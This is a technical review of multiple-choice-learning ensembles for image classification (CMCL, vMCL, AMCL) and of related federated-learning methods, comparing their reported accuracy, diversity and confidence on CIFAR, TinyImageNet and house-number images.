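$$L_{\text{A}} = \min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big[ v_i^m \, \ell\big(y_i, P_m(y \mid x_i)\big) - \beta\,(1 - v_i^m) \ln a_m(x_i) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{m=1}^{M} v_i^m = K \ \text{ for every } i$$

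Kim and colleagues write the second term as a KL divergence from a target with all its probability on the extra class. That divergence equals $-\ln a_m(x_i)$, so it is ordinary cross-entropy with the label "not mine". If an airplane specialist assigns a picture of a ship a probability of 0.97 for "airplane" and 0.01 for "not mine", the penalty is 4.6 before weighting. The gradient is 0.97 on the "airplane" score and −0.99 on the "not mine" score.

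This target is also less sensitive to small errors than CMCL's. A uniform prediction requires ten equal scores, and if one is higher than the others by 1, its class gets a probability of 0.23 instead of 0.10. In an AMCL member whose "not mine" score is 7 above all the others, the same error raises the class's probability only from 0.0009 to 0.0025. Small score differences in members outside their specialty therefore have much less effect on the ensemble average.

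Kim and colleagues illustrate the combined prediction with a picture of an airplane. Member A specialises in dogs and member B in airplanes.

| | Dog | Airplane | Not mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMCL, member A | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| CMCL, member B | 0 | 1 | |
| CMCL, average | 1/4 | 3/4 | |
| AMCL, member A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AMCL, member B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AMCL, average without the extra class | 0 | 1/2 | |
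| AMCL, after rescaling to a sum of 1 | 0 | 1 | |

They then trained small networks on only the dogs and airplanes of CIFAR-10. On the test pictures, CMCL's confidence was mostly near 0.75 and AMCL's was near 1, as the example predicts. The two methods were almost equally accurate, with top-1 errors of 3.21% for CMCL and 3.12% for AMCL, a difference of about two pictures in 2,000. The oracle error was 0.21% for CMCL and 0.03% for AMCL. Kim and colleagues describe this as a relative reduction of up to 85.71%, but it amounts to only about four pictures. So the extra class mainly changed the confidence, bringing it much closer to the measured accuracy of about 97%.

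### Specialties fixed by class

In the first phase, AMCL assigns each image to members by their losses, much as CMCL does. With five members and $K = 1$, one member is trained to accept each image and the other four to reject it. If the penalty weight $\beta$ is large, most members soon learn to reject everything. Kim and colleagues report that in extreme cases some members specialise in all the images and the others in none. In an ensemble of five ResNet-10 networks, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 increased the oracle error from 2.38% to 5.81%. Kim and colleagues therefore set $\beta$ to 0.01 in their other experiments.

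After five epochs (passes through the training set), AMCL switches to what Kim and colleagues call memory-based assignment. For the rest of training, it assigns every image of a class to the $K$ members that were assigned the most images of that class so far. The cat specialist therefore trains on every cat image with the label "cat", even if every other member gives that image a higher probability of being a cat. The penalty for unassigned examples continues with a new weight, $\gamma$.

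Without this rule, some images of unusual cats keep going to other members. Kim and colleagues found that after ten epochs of CMCL, about 2% to 3% of each class's images were still going to the wrong member. Such mistakes should do more damage in AMCL, because when a cat image is assigned to another member, the cat specialist trains on it with the label "not mine", which directly contradicts the label it gets for other cats. CMCL's uniform target contradicts that label less, since it still gives "cat" a tenth of the probability.

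The drawback of the fixed rule is that a specialty must consist of whole classes. Under loss-based assignment, two members could in principle divide the cats by pose or background, but the fixed rule prevents this at $K = 1$.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty weight $\gamma$ in this second phase also matters, although they saw no apparent trend. For each of the three smallest values of $\beta$, the top-1 error is lowest at $\gamma = 0.5$, between 11.6% and 12.6%. It rises to about 14% at $\gamma = 0.01$ and to between 13.2% and 13.8% at $\gamma = 2$. A weak penalty probably leaves some specialists confident enough outside their own classes to outweigh the right specialist, while a strong one may lead specialists to reject some of their own images.

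### Restoring general features

AMCL also discards information, because it gives a dog specialist the same label for ships, frogs and trucks. The specialist is therefore not trained to tell them apart, even though the features that separate them might help it recognise dogs. Kim and colleagues expect this to worsen the weak generalisation that Mun and colleagues found in specialists.

The proposed remedy is a feature fusion module just before the first pooling layer. It combines the early features of all the members into one set, using an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each feature. Every member continues from this shared set, so no member can run on its own, as is also the case with CMCL's feature sharing.

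### The CIFAR-10 ablation

Kim and colleagues tested the parts separately with ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks.

| Ensemble | Oracle error | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.10% | 10.18% |
| MCL | 3.27% | 56.54% |
| CMCL | 3.36% | 10.83% |
| vMCL | 3.54% | 11.49% |
| AMCL, auxiliary class only | 3.42% | 12.42% |
| AMCL, auxiliary class and memory-based assignment | 2.54% | 11.63% |
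| AMCL, auxiliary class and feature fusion | 3.13% | 10.86% |
| AMCL, all three parts | 2.14% | 9.74% |

Explicit rejection through the auxiliary class alone removes most of plain MCL's error in the averaged prediction. But the remaining top-1 error, 12.42%, is higher than that of CMCL, vMCL and ordinary averaging. Adding memory-based assignment lowers it by 0.79 points, adding feature fusion lowers it by 1.56, and adding both lowers it by 2.68. Only the version with all three components beats the independent ensemble.

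The fusion module seems to be essential to that result. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with CMCL's feature sharing, the top-1 error was 10.34%, and with vMCL's shared layers it was 10.91%. The independent ensemble, which shared no features, did better at 10.18%. Lee and colleagues found that feature sharing also improves an independent ensemble, so a fusion module might have lowered that ensemble's error too.

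The ablation doesn't show whether rejection is a better target than a uniform prediction, because it doesn't test CMCL with memory-based assignment and the fusion module. In the table's only direct comparison, CMCL did better than the auxiliary class alone. AMCL's advantage could come from the other two components, or the auxiliary class might help only when assignments are clean. AMCL also did well against the other MCL methods in Kim and colleagues' larger experiments, but those tested all three components together.

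### When every member rejects a picture

AMCL's last step deletes the "not mine" probabilities and rescales the rest to sum to one. If $p_{m,c}$ is member $m$'s probability for class $c$, the combined prediction is

$$q_c = \frac{\sum_{m} p_{m,c}}{\sum_{m} (1 - a_m)} = \sum_{m} \frac{1 - a_m}{\sum_{n} (1 - a_n)} \cdot \frac{p_{m,c}}{1 - a_m}$$

The second form is a weighted average. The last fraction is the member's answer as if it had no extra class, and the fraction before it is the member's weight. The weights sum to 1 even if every $a_m$ is close to 1, as do the weights in vMCL and resilient MCL on an unfamiliar input.

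Suppose five members are given a picture of a ship and then a picture of a house number. On the ship, the ship specialist assigns 0.97 to "ship" and 0.02 to "not my class", while the other four each assign 0.99 to "not my class". On the house number, four members each assign 0.9999 to "not my class". The fifth, which specialises in airplanes and cats, assigns 0.99 to "not my class", 0.0095 to "airplane" and 0.0005 to "cat".

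| | Ship | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "not mine" | 0.796 | 0.998 |
| Probability left for the ten classes, summed over members | 1.02 | 0.0104 |
| Largest sum for one class | "ship", 0.97 | "airplane", 0.0095 |
| Confidence after rescaling | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The evidence for "airplane" is about a hundred times weaker than the evidence for "ship", but the rescaled confidences are nearly the same. (Under CMCL, the ship would get about 0.27 and a fully unfamiliar picture 0.10.) Training does little to prevent this, because once "not mine" has a probability of 0.99, the gradient on the "airplane" score is at most 0.01, so a large gap between the "airplane" and "cat" scores can remain.

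Rescaling divides every class's score by the same number, so it changes the confidence but not which class ranks first. AMCL's error rates would be the same without it. A user who needs that confidence has to keep the rejection value separately.

One candidate is the total probability that the members assign to the ten classes. It should be about $K$ for a familiar picture, because $K$ members accept it. In the table it is 1.02 for the ship and 0.01 for the house number, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. It can also reveal a conflict. If the ship and airplane specialists both accept a picture, the sum is about 2, while the rescaled prediction is an even split. The average probability of "not mine" is less convenient, because four of the five members should reject even a familiar picture when $K = 1$.

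The 2015 method of Hinton and colleagues avoids the false confidence by keeping each member's "not my class" probability in the calculation. Each of the five members assigns almost no probability to its own classes, but the combined distribution has to sum to one. If the specialties don't overlap and together cover all ten classes, and there is no general network, the distribution closest to the members' outputs gives each specialty about a fifth of the probability, and "airplane" gets 0.22 instead of 0.91.

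A separate "not my class" output helps only if members use it to reject unfamiliar pictures. Kim and colleagues tested this with pictures of house numbers and found that members gave the extra class a high probability. The output is also useful for familiar classes, since every member may reject an unusual example, such as an oddly lit ship. The ensemble can still return its most likely class for that picture, but it shouldn't report 91% confidence.

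### Clients without the other classes

In federated learning, specialists arise without a dedicated training rule because the participants, called clients, hold data from different classes. A "not my class" output would be useful there too, but a client without pictures of ships cannot train it the way an AMCL member does, on real pictures of ships labelled "not mine".

Changing the output layer alone doesn't fix overconfidence outside a member's specialty. *OvA-LP* (2025) replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so raising one class's probability no longer lowers the others. All the outputs can then be low at once, which would amount to a rejection. But a client with only dog pictures has no example for which its "dog" output should be low, so training can push that output up for every picture. The client needs pictures to reject, and the methods differ mainly in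 where they get them.

In one-shot federated learning, each client sends its model to the server only once, and the server lets the models vote on new inputs. Confident errors on classes that a client lacks can spoil this vote. *Towards Addressing Label Skews in One-Shot Federated Learning* (Diao, Li and He, 2023) proposes FedOV, which treats this as open-set recognition, meaning classifying known classes while flagging unknown ones. FedOV gives each model an "unknown" output, so the model can vote "unknown" instead of for a wrong class. It makes the training examples for this output from the client's own pictures.

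To train that output, Diao and colleagues damage the client's pictures by pasting, swapping, rotating, erasing, blurring or cropping parts of them, and label the results "unknown". They then make small adversarial changes that push the model toward a known class, but keep the "unknown" label, so the model has to learn to reject inputs that resemble its own classes. They also tried pictures from a generative model, according to the notes to their released code (Xtra-Computing's *FedOV*, 2022), but dropped them because the settings were hard to tune and the voting accuracy was low.

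*FedOS* (Mohamad, Neubert and Argayo, 2022) trains a generative model on half of Tiny ImageNet, a separate dataset with many kinds of object, and sends it to every client to produce artificial "unknown" pictures. FedOS averages the clients' weights into one model instead of having the clients vote, and switches off the "unknown" output before the model classifies anything. The "unknown" class therefore helps only during training, by giving a client with a single class something to distinguish it from.

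The benefit was unclear when most clients held a single class. After 125 rounds of training, FedOS had a relative accuracy of 46.60%, below the 51.75% of FedIR, a method that reweights the clients' examples. After 500 rounds, FedOS reached 69.11%, compared with 69.03% for FedIR and 60.75% for plain averaging. With a milder imbalance, FedOS reached 95.85% after 500 rounds, while the best of the three alternatives reached 91.40%. Mohamad and colleagues say that limited computing power restricted their experiments.

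Real pictures of the missing classes would be better examples. *Turning the Curse of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning into a Blessing* (2023) proposes using other clients' classes as substitutes for real outliers, much as AMCL uses other members' images.

### Public pictures labelled "unknown"

Ye, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *FedCC*, give every client the same set of public pictures without labels. Clients exchange only their predictions on these pictures, so the server never needs their data or weights during training. Each client first trains on its private data, then gives every public picture a mixed label, with a share $\alpha$ on the class its model predicts and $1-\alpha$ on "unknown":

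$$\alpha(x) = \frac{h_0 - \min\big(h_0, H(x)\big)}{h_0 + \ln(C - J + 1)}$$

Here $J$ is the number of classes for which the client has many examples, and $H(x)$ is the entropy of its prediction on the public picture. The term $h_0$ is the entropy of its slightly smoothed prediction on a blank, single-colour picture, which shows how strongly the model favours certain classes when the picture gives no information. The formula gives more weight to "unknown" when the client lacks many classes or its prediction on the public picture is uncertain.

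If a client has only dog pictures, the model predicts "dog" even on the blank picture. With ten classes and Ye and colleagues' settings, $h_0$ is about 0.009 and the logarithm is 2.30, so $\alpha$ can't exceed 0.004. The client therefore gives every public picture, including those of dogs, an "unknown" score of at least 99.6%.

This can still work because the private pictures of dogs outweigh the public ones. The loss on public pictures has a weight of 0.2, and about a tenth of them show dogs, so for dogs the label "dog" has a total weight of 1 and "unknown" about 0.02. A model that can recognise dogs therefore minimises its loss by giving them "dog" with a probability of 0.98. Its only labels for ships are the public ones, which are all "unknown", so it learns to output "unknown" for ships.

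The server weights each client's prediction in proportion to one minus its "unknown" probability, averages the predictions, deletes the "unknown" entry and rescales the rest. This has the same problem as AMCL, and it also counts each rejection twice, because a client that rejects a picture already gives little probability to the known classes. With the five predictions on the house number from the earlier example, FedCC's rule would give "airplane" 0.95 instead of AMCL's 0.91. The server also sends its rescaled predictions back to the clients as training targets, so false confidence could spread from one round to the next.

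Ye and colleagues report a large gain when the clients' classes barely overlap. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, FedCC was 67.3% accurate, while none of the fifteen baselines exceeded 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With two classes per client, FedCC reached 68.2%. Under a much milder imbalance it reached 74.7%, below one baseline's 76.6%, so the extra "not my class" output helps most when clients are extreme specialists.

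There are two reasons for caution about the 67.3%. First, the public pictures were 10% of CIFAR-10's own training set, so they included the classes each client lacked. An unrelated public collection might teach the clients less about what to reject. However, several baselines also used unlabelled public pictures, so access to them doesn't explain the whole gap. Second, Ye and colleagues didn't test FedOV, which they consider hard to apply to unlabelled data. The comparison therefore shows the value of an "unknown" answer over having none, but not whether public pictures are a better source of examples than damaged private ones.

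### Longer training in FedOV

*FedLPA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares its method with FedOV. FedLPA combines the clients' weights layer by layer, using an estimate of how precisely each client's data determines them, and has no "unknown" class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with two digits per client, longer training on the clients' own data had opposite effects on the two methods.

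| Passes through each client's data | FedOV accuracy | FedLPA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.0% | 47.9% |
| 200 | 64.5% | 69.6% |

FedOV was far ahead after short training but lost 6.5 points with longer training. The drop may occur because the models gradually learn to detect the damage in the artificial pictures, such as a pasted edge, instead of learning what their own digits look like. They would then reject damaged pictures more reliably but accept an undamaged digit from another client. Nobody has tested this explanation here, and 200 passes is far more than the default of five in FedOV's released code.

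Liu and colleagues also object that FedOV reveals information about the clients' labels. If a hospital's model outputs "unknown" for every scan of a certain disease, anyone with access to the model can infer that the hospital trained it on few or no patients with that disease.

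## Whether the fixes cost accuracy or diversity

CMCL, vMCL and AMCL all undo most of the damage that overconfident specialists do to an ensemble's combined answer, but their designers disagree about the drawbacks of each fix. Tian and colleagues claim that CMCL's uniform target makes the members less specialised, so the ensemble more often has no member with the right answer. A broader objection to all three methods is that an ensemble whose members never specialise avoids the problem and may be just as accurate.

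### The cost of uniform targets

Tian and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks, each with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and averaged the results of five runs.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 top-1 | CIFAR-10 oracle | SVHN top-1 | SVHN oracle | CIFAR-100 top-1 | CIFAR-100 oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15.74% | 7.20% | 5.64% | 3.02% | 41.95% | 26.49% |
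| MCL | 58.56% | 2.43% | 35.74% | 1.55% | 52.86% | 24.38% |
| CMCL | 13.82% | 2.98% | 6.43% | 1.62% | 41.25% | 26.76% |
| vMCL | 12.03% | 1.37% | 5.88% | 1.22% | 38.07% | 19.32% |

CMCL's oracle error is higher than plain MCL's on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it is slightly higher than even the independent ensemble's. vMCL has the lowest oracle error on all three datasets and the lowest top-1 error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the independent ensemble has a lower top-1 error on SVHN.

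Much of CMCL's extra oracle error on CIFAR-10 may come from cats. In the CMCL ensemble whose class accuracies Tian and colleagues published, no member classified even half of the cats correctly, and the five members' accuracies on cats add up to 88.6%. Even if no two members were right about the same cat, at least 11.4% of cats were misclassified by all five. Cats make up a tenth of the test images, so they add at least 1.14 percentage points to the oracle error, more than the 0.55-point difference between CMCL and plain MCL. In the vMCL ensemble, one member classified 95.6% of cats correctly.

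A higher oracle error doesn't always mean that the members have learned less. A plain MCL member that specialises in dogs and trucks answers "dog" for almost any animal, so it is scored as correct on a strange-looking dog that it can't really recognise. A CMCL member may mistake the same dog for an example from another member's specialty and give it a nearly uniform prediction, which counts as correct only if "dog" happens to get the highest probability.

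vMCL's lead in top-1 error depends on its shared layers and choice network. Without one or both of them, its top-1 error was about the same as CMCL's or worse, but its oracle error was still 1.79% or lower. The evidence that vMCL preserves diversity is therefore stronger than the evidence that its loss gives better combined answers.

### The reversed order on larger networks

Two years later, Kim and colleagues re-ran the earlier methods with five larger networks per ensemble. They used the two CIFAR datasets and TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 500 training images per class. These are the top-1 errors, averaged over three runs.

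| Network | Dataset | Independent | CMCL | vMCL | AMCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8.26% | 7.72% | 11.43% | 7.24% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 10.00% | 8.13% | 12.05% | 7.42% |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-10 | 7.53% | 7.52% | 8.67% | 7.05% |
| VGGNet-16 | CIFAR-100 | 31.08% | 29.29% | 43.77% | 28.58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34.47% | 29.73% | 33.35% | 27.94% |
| GoogLeNet | CIFAR-100 | 25.65% | 25.97% | 26.67% | 24.42% |
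| VGGNet-16 | TinyImageNet | 40.63% | 40.88% | 56.02% | 38.59% |
| ResNet-34 | TinyImageNet | 38.03% | 39.17% | 39.42% | 36.94% |
| GoogLeNet | TinyImageNet | 32.77% | 33.06% | 33.07% | 31.65% |

Here CMCL beats vMCL in every row, though only by 0.01 points in the last. CMCL also has the lower oracle error in seven of the nine rows. With VGGNet-16 on CIFAR-100, for example, CMCL's oracle error is 16.63% and vMCL's is 24.19%.

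Chance can't explain the larger gaps. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CMCL and vMCL differ by 3.92 points, while the standard deviations over the three runs are about 0.2. Network size doesn't fully explain the gaps either, because Tian and colleagues also found vMCL ahead of CMCL with ResNet-20, though they published those results only as charts.

The overlap $K$ accounts for part of the conflict. The vMCL objective assigns each image to one member, while Kim and colleagues tried $K$ from 1 to 4 for each method and reported the value with the lowest harmonic mean of oracle and top-1 error. In the five comparisons they also published at $K = 1$, vMCL has a lower oracle error than CMCL, by 0.24 to 0.99 points. In a sixth, with ResNet-18 and apparently also at $K = 1$, CMCL has the lower oracle error, by 0.18 points. So the two papers' results roughly agree about diversity when each example has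 a single specialist. But CMCL still has the lower top-1 error in all six comparisons, so $K$ doesn't explain why the order of the combined answers reversed.

Another possible cause is how Kim and colleagues implemented vMCL. They write that they computed top-1 error by averaging the outputs of all the models. An equal average would put vMCL at a disadvantage, because its members can stay confidently wrong as long as the choice network gives them low weights. Yet vMCL's top-1 error with GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10 at $K = 1$ was 11.61%, compared with 50.90% for plain MCL. Overconfident members would probably have produced a much higher error under an equal average. This suggests that the re-run either kept the learned weights or trained vMCL without the choice network, which is part of the method.

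Tuning could also matter, because Tian and colleagues chose a different margin for each dataset, while Kim and colleagues give no margin for their vMCL runs. The 43.77% on CIFAR-100 looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method, because plain MCL had only 32.06% in the same setting.

Both papers also tested the methods on iCoseg, a set of photographs in which the model separates the foreground from the background. A single network had almost the same error in both papers (15.41% in 2019 and 15.05% in 2021), which makes their results for five-member ensembles easier to compare.

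| Ensemble | 2019: oracle | 2019: top-1 | 2021: oracle | 2021: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCL | 6.35% | 14.96% | 9.37% | 11.82% |
| CMCL | 7.80% | 10.36% | 9.75% | 10.58% |
| vMCL | 3.07% | 10.28% | 9.44% | 12.06% |

CMCL's top-1 error is nearly the same in the two papers, but vMCL's oracle error is three times as high in the second. The networks and the random splits of the photographs differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that vMCL's results are harder to reproduce than CMCL's.

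Each comparison comes from a paper introducing a competing method, and the new method wins each time. Kim and colleagues had no obvious reason to prefer CMCL to vMCL, so their ranking of those two deserves somewhat more weight than their ranking of AMCL above both. However, they had little reason to spend time tuning CMCL or vMCL.

### Less specialisation, fewer errors

Kim and colleagues' top-1 errors for five GoogLeNets at separate values of $K$ show how much of the fixes' accuracy depends on overlap.

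| Overlap | CIFAR-10: CMCL | CIFAR-10: vMCL | CIFAR-10: AMCL | CIFAR-100: CMCL | CIFAR-100: vMCL | CIFAR-100: AMCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 10.08% | 11.61% | 8.73% | 34.55% | 36.57% | 33.71% |
| K = 2 | 8.03% | 9.24% | 7.65% | 29.39% | 32.82% | 28.99% |
| K = 3 | 7.52% | 8.67% | 7.05% | 26.94% | 28.36% | 26.25% |
| K = 4 | 7.23% | 8.23% | 7.09% | 25.97% | 26.67% | 24.42% |
| Independent | 7.53% | 7.53% | 7.53% | 25.65% | 25.65% | 25.65% |

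At $K = 1$, where the members specialise most, every fix is less accurate than the independent ensemble. The gap is large on TinyImageNet, where the three fixes have top-1 errors between 50.43% and 52.23%, compared with 32.77% for the independent ensemble. Their oracle errors are also higher, even though the independent ensemble is supposed to lack diversity. On CIFAR-10, the oracle error is 4.57% for CMCL, 4.33% for vMCL and 3.42% for AMCL, compared with 3.22% for the independent ensemble. The fixes become competitive when three or four of the five members learn each image's label, but the members are then barely specialised.

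In the ResNet-18 ablation, too, the independent ensemble had a lower top-1 error than CMCL and vMCL, and only the full version of AMCL beat it. In the table of nine settings, vMCL beat the independent ensemble only once. CMCL beat it in all three CIFAR-10 rows but in none of the TinyImageNet rows, which fits the finding by Mun and colleagues that specialists perform worse when each class has few examples.

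AMCL beats the independent ensemble in all nine rows, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Only AMCL has a module that shares features between members. Kim and colleagues also chose the best of four values of $K$ for AMCL, while an independent ensemble has no $K$ to choose. They seem to have departed from their own rule for GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100, where $K = 3$ has a slightly lower harmonic mean than $K = 4$ (16.78 against 16.85) but the main results include the $K = 4$ figure. With $K = 3$, AMCL would have lost that row, at 26.25% against the independent ensemble's 25.65%.

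Specialisation does better in larger ensembles with plenty of data. With ten small ResNet-10 networks and $K = 4$, CMCL had a top-1 error of 9.24% on CIFAR-10 and AMCL 8.26%, compared with 12.11% for the independent ensemble. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, CMCL's error was slightly higher than the independent ensemble's (34.67% against 34.26%), but AMCL still had the lowest error, at 32.17%.

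### Forcing members to disagree

Research on other kinds of ensemble also casts doubt on the idea that more diversity is better. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles with extra loss terms that rewarded or penalised disagreement. They measure diversity as the members' average loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction, so

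$$\text{ensemble loss} = \text{average member loss} - \text{diversity}$$

More diversity lowers an ensemble's loss only if the gain from diversity exceeds any harm to the individual members. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. Among 134 large-network ensembles, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. Penalising disagreement left 74% of 149 large-network ensembles at least as good as before. On ImageNet, the strongest reward for disagreement lowered the accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks from 71.49% to 70.16%.

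Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to the large networks' many confident, correct predictions. If two members both give the right class 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less sure of it. A training term that forces diversity can't target only the images the ensemble would otherwise get wrong. In their tests, the images most affected by forced diversity were mainly ones that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly.

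None of their four loss terms is MCL, and the argument applies only partly to CMCL. Suppose one specialist gives the right class a probability of 0.97 and four outsiders give each of ten classes 0.1. The average member loss is 1.85, the diversity is 0.55 and the ensemble loss is 1.29. If five ordinary members all give the right class 0.97, the diversity is zero and the ensemble loss is 0.03. Specialisation makes the loss much worse, but both ensembles predict the right class, because the outsiders' uniform predictions add equally to every class and so can't change which one ranks first.

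Abe and colleagues also report finding no published method that gained significantly from forced diversity in large networks without extra training data. CMCL and AMCL seem to be exceptions, because their designers report gains with VGGNet, ResNet and GoogLeNet. Shared features may explain some of those gains. Kim and colleagues also trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), and their independent ensembles misclassified 7.5% to 10% of CIFAR-10, which left more errors for diversity to correct than a better-trained ensemble would have.

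Training the members together on their combined answer can reduce accuracy. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared it with independent training on ImageNet for eight kinds of ensemble, and independent training was more accurate for all eight. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks was 68.10% accurate when they were trained separately and 62.74% when they were trained jointly. With SqueezeNet, a much smaller network, the figures were 56.25% and 42.69%.

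Ensemble members trained on their combined prediction can create diversity that doesn't improve that prediction. If the right answer is 10, two members that predict 15 and 5 have a perfect average and a squared-error diversity of 25. Their errors cancel on training data but may not on new data, so the ensemble generalises worse. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. vMCL may be exposed to it because its hinge loss acts on the combined prediction, though its members also receive a separate loss on their own examples. Nobody has tested vMCL for collusion here.

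A less risky option is to train the members separately and make only the tuning decisions jointly. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* tested this on image, graph, table and text data, for example by stopping all members when the ensemble's performance stopped improving instead of stopping each at its own best point. Joint tuning generally matched or beat individual tuning, but the benefit varied widely between tasks.

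More recent work suggests that an intermediate amount of diversity is best. Şuteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, built ensembles whose members share one network but weight its features differently. A temperature setting controls how many members rely on each feature, from one to all of them. With a large network on CIFAR-100, the best trade-off between accuracy and calibration came at an intermediate temperature. The overlap $K$ plays a similar role in an MCL ensemble, and AMCL's best CIFAR-10 result above also came at an intermediate value, $K = 3$. However, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) found that making ensemble members more diverse didn't improve results for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

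A low oracle error is also weak evidence that an ensemble will be useful. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every possible group of three from 30 general-purpose language models, with each group voting on multiple-choice questions. An oracle that picked a correct member whenever there was one would have beaten the best single model in every group, but the actual vote did so in only 9.98% of groups. One intuitive measure of diversity, the share of questions that two models don't both answer correctly, was almost perfectly correlated with low accuracy. Selecting models that score high on this measure therefore mostly means selecting less accurate ones.

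### Why specialists could still be better

A theoretical result supports specialists. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2021) examines how accurate an ensemble can be if only the accuracy of each member is known. In its example, three classifiers decide whether a patient has an eye disease, each from its own image of the retina. Half of the patients have the disease, and each classifier is right 70% of the time.

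A generalist is 70% confident in every answer. Three generalists can do no better than a majority vote, which is right when at least two of them are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A specialist in this theory is completely certain on 40% of images and guesses on the other 60%, so it is also right 70% of the time ($0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5$). The ensemble gives more weight to more confident answers, so one certain specialist settles the matter. The chance that none of the three is certain is $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and the ensemble then guesses:

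$$(1 - 0.216) + 0.216 \times 0.5 = 0.892$$

Classifiers with the same individual accuracy therefore form an ensemble that is 78% accurate if they are generalists and 89% accurate if they are specialists. Meyen and colleagues prove that these are the lowest and highest possible ensemble accuracies under their assumptions. Ensembles of classifiers whose confidence varies more gradually fall in between, at 82% in one example.

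The ensemble's 89% accuracy depends on the specialists having low confidence when they are guessing. If they were highly confident even then, confidence would no longer show which answers were reliable. The ensemble would have to count the three votes equally, each right 70% of the time, and its accuracy would fall back to 78%. The specialists' whole advantage therefore comes from having low confidence when they don't know the answer, which plain MCL fails to train them to do.

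Unlike MCL's specialists, these also don't divide the inputs among themselves. Meyen and colleagues assume that the members' confidences are independent, so one member's certainty doesn't make the others more likely to guess. In the example, all three are certain 6.4% of the time, while 21.6% of patients get no certain answer. Three coordinated specialists could cover every patient if each were certain on only a third of the cases, so dividing the inputs could in principle work even better. But if all the members receive the same picture, it may be hard for all of them, and coordination would not then produce a certain answer.

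The theorem compares specialists and generalists of equal accuracy, but MCL produces specialists that are less accurate overall than generalists. In the ensembles for which Tian and colleagues published class accuracies, the independent members classified about 82% of all CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the CMCL members about 20%. A CMCL ensemble has to make up that difference by relying on the right member for each image.

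## Whether the fixes hold on inputs that no member was trained on

None of the three fixes trains directly on pictures that are unfamiliar to every member, such as photographs of house numbers. CMCL and AMCL penalise a member's confident answers on examples not assigned to it, but those examples are always familiar to some other member. vMCL's hinge loss also uses only the training set. Any uncertainty the members show about house numbers is therefore a by-product of training on other pictures, such as ships, frogs and trucks.

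### How doubt could spread to unfamiliar inputs

When a CMCL specialist in dogs and cats is given an unfamiliar picture, such as a house number, its prediction will be confident if the picture's features, as learned by the network, are close to those of dogs or cats, and nearly uniform if they are close to those of the other eight classes, such as trucks.

Training only has to separate the two groups, so the boundary may not surround the dogs and cats. Suppose the network relies on one feature, which is about 2 for dogs and cats and about −2 for everything else in CIFAR-10. A boundary at 0 separates them perfectly, but it also puts an image of a house number with a value of 8 on the dog-and-cat side, further from the boundary than any real dog. More varied unassigned examples make this less likely, because some of them will also have large values, and excluding them requires a tighter boundary.

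The ensemble also needs every member to be unsure at the same time, which is hardest when the unfamiliar picture resembles a training class. For example, the ship specialist trained on dogs as unassigned examples, so it will probably also be unsure about a photograph of a wolf. But the dog specialist learned to be confident about dogs, and its unassigned examples contain nothing closer to a wolf than a deer or a horse. Every training class is some member's specialty, so when a picture resembles a training class, at least one specialist learned to be confident on pictures like it, and the penalty works only on the other members.

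### The tests on house numbers

Lee and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers by plotting the entropy of one MCL member, one CMCL member, and the averaged prediction of five independent networks. The independent networks had also trained on slightly altered pictures, a recommended way to improve uncertainty estimates. The CMCL member had high entropy on the house numbers, while the MCL member and the independent ensemble were overconfident. Lee and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and conclude that CMCL's confidence is significantly better than the independent ensemble's.

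The problem with the comparison is that a CMCL member with two classes of its own is trained to be unsure about the other 80% of CIFAR-10, whereas an independent ensemble has to be confident on all ten classes. The CMCL member's high entropy on house numbers therefore doesn't distinguish them from most CIFAR-10 images. The comparison also sets one CMCL member against an average of five independent members, but averaging doesn't make the independent ensemble look worse, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is never lower than the members' mean entropy.

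The CMCL ensemble can detect house numbers only if its averaged predictions for them differ from those for ships. With one specialist at 0.97 and four uniform outsiders, the averaged prediction for a ship has an entropy of 2.18 nats, compared with 2.30 for a house number on which all five members are uniform. That gap is small, and outsiders that aren't exactly uniform could obscure it. Five independent members at 0.97 have an averaged entropy of only 0.20 on a ship, so their ensemble could be too confident about house numbers and still be less confident about most of them than about ships. An AUROC for each ensemble would show which one separates the two kinds of picture better, but Lee and colleagues published only histograms, and only for small networks.

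Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on AMCL with five ResNet-18 networks and an overlap of $K = 1$. The members gave house numbers a high probability of "not my class", almost as high as they gave to familiar pictures outside their specialties. This is good evidence that members also reject inputs from outside the training classes. But the result is again a plot of distributions without a detection rate, and it doesn't show how often at least one of the five members accepted a house number.

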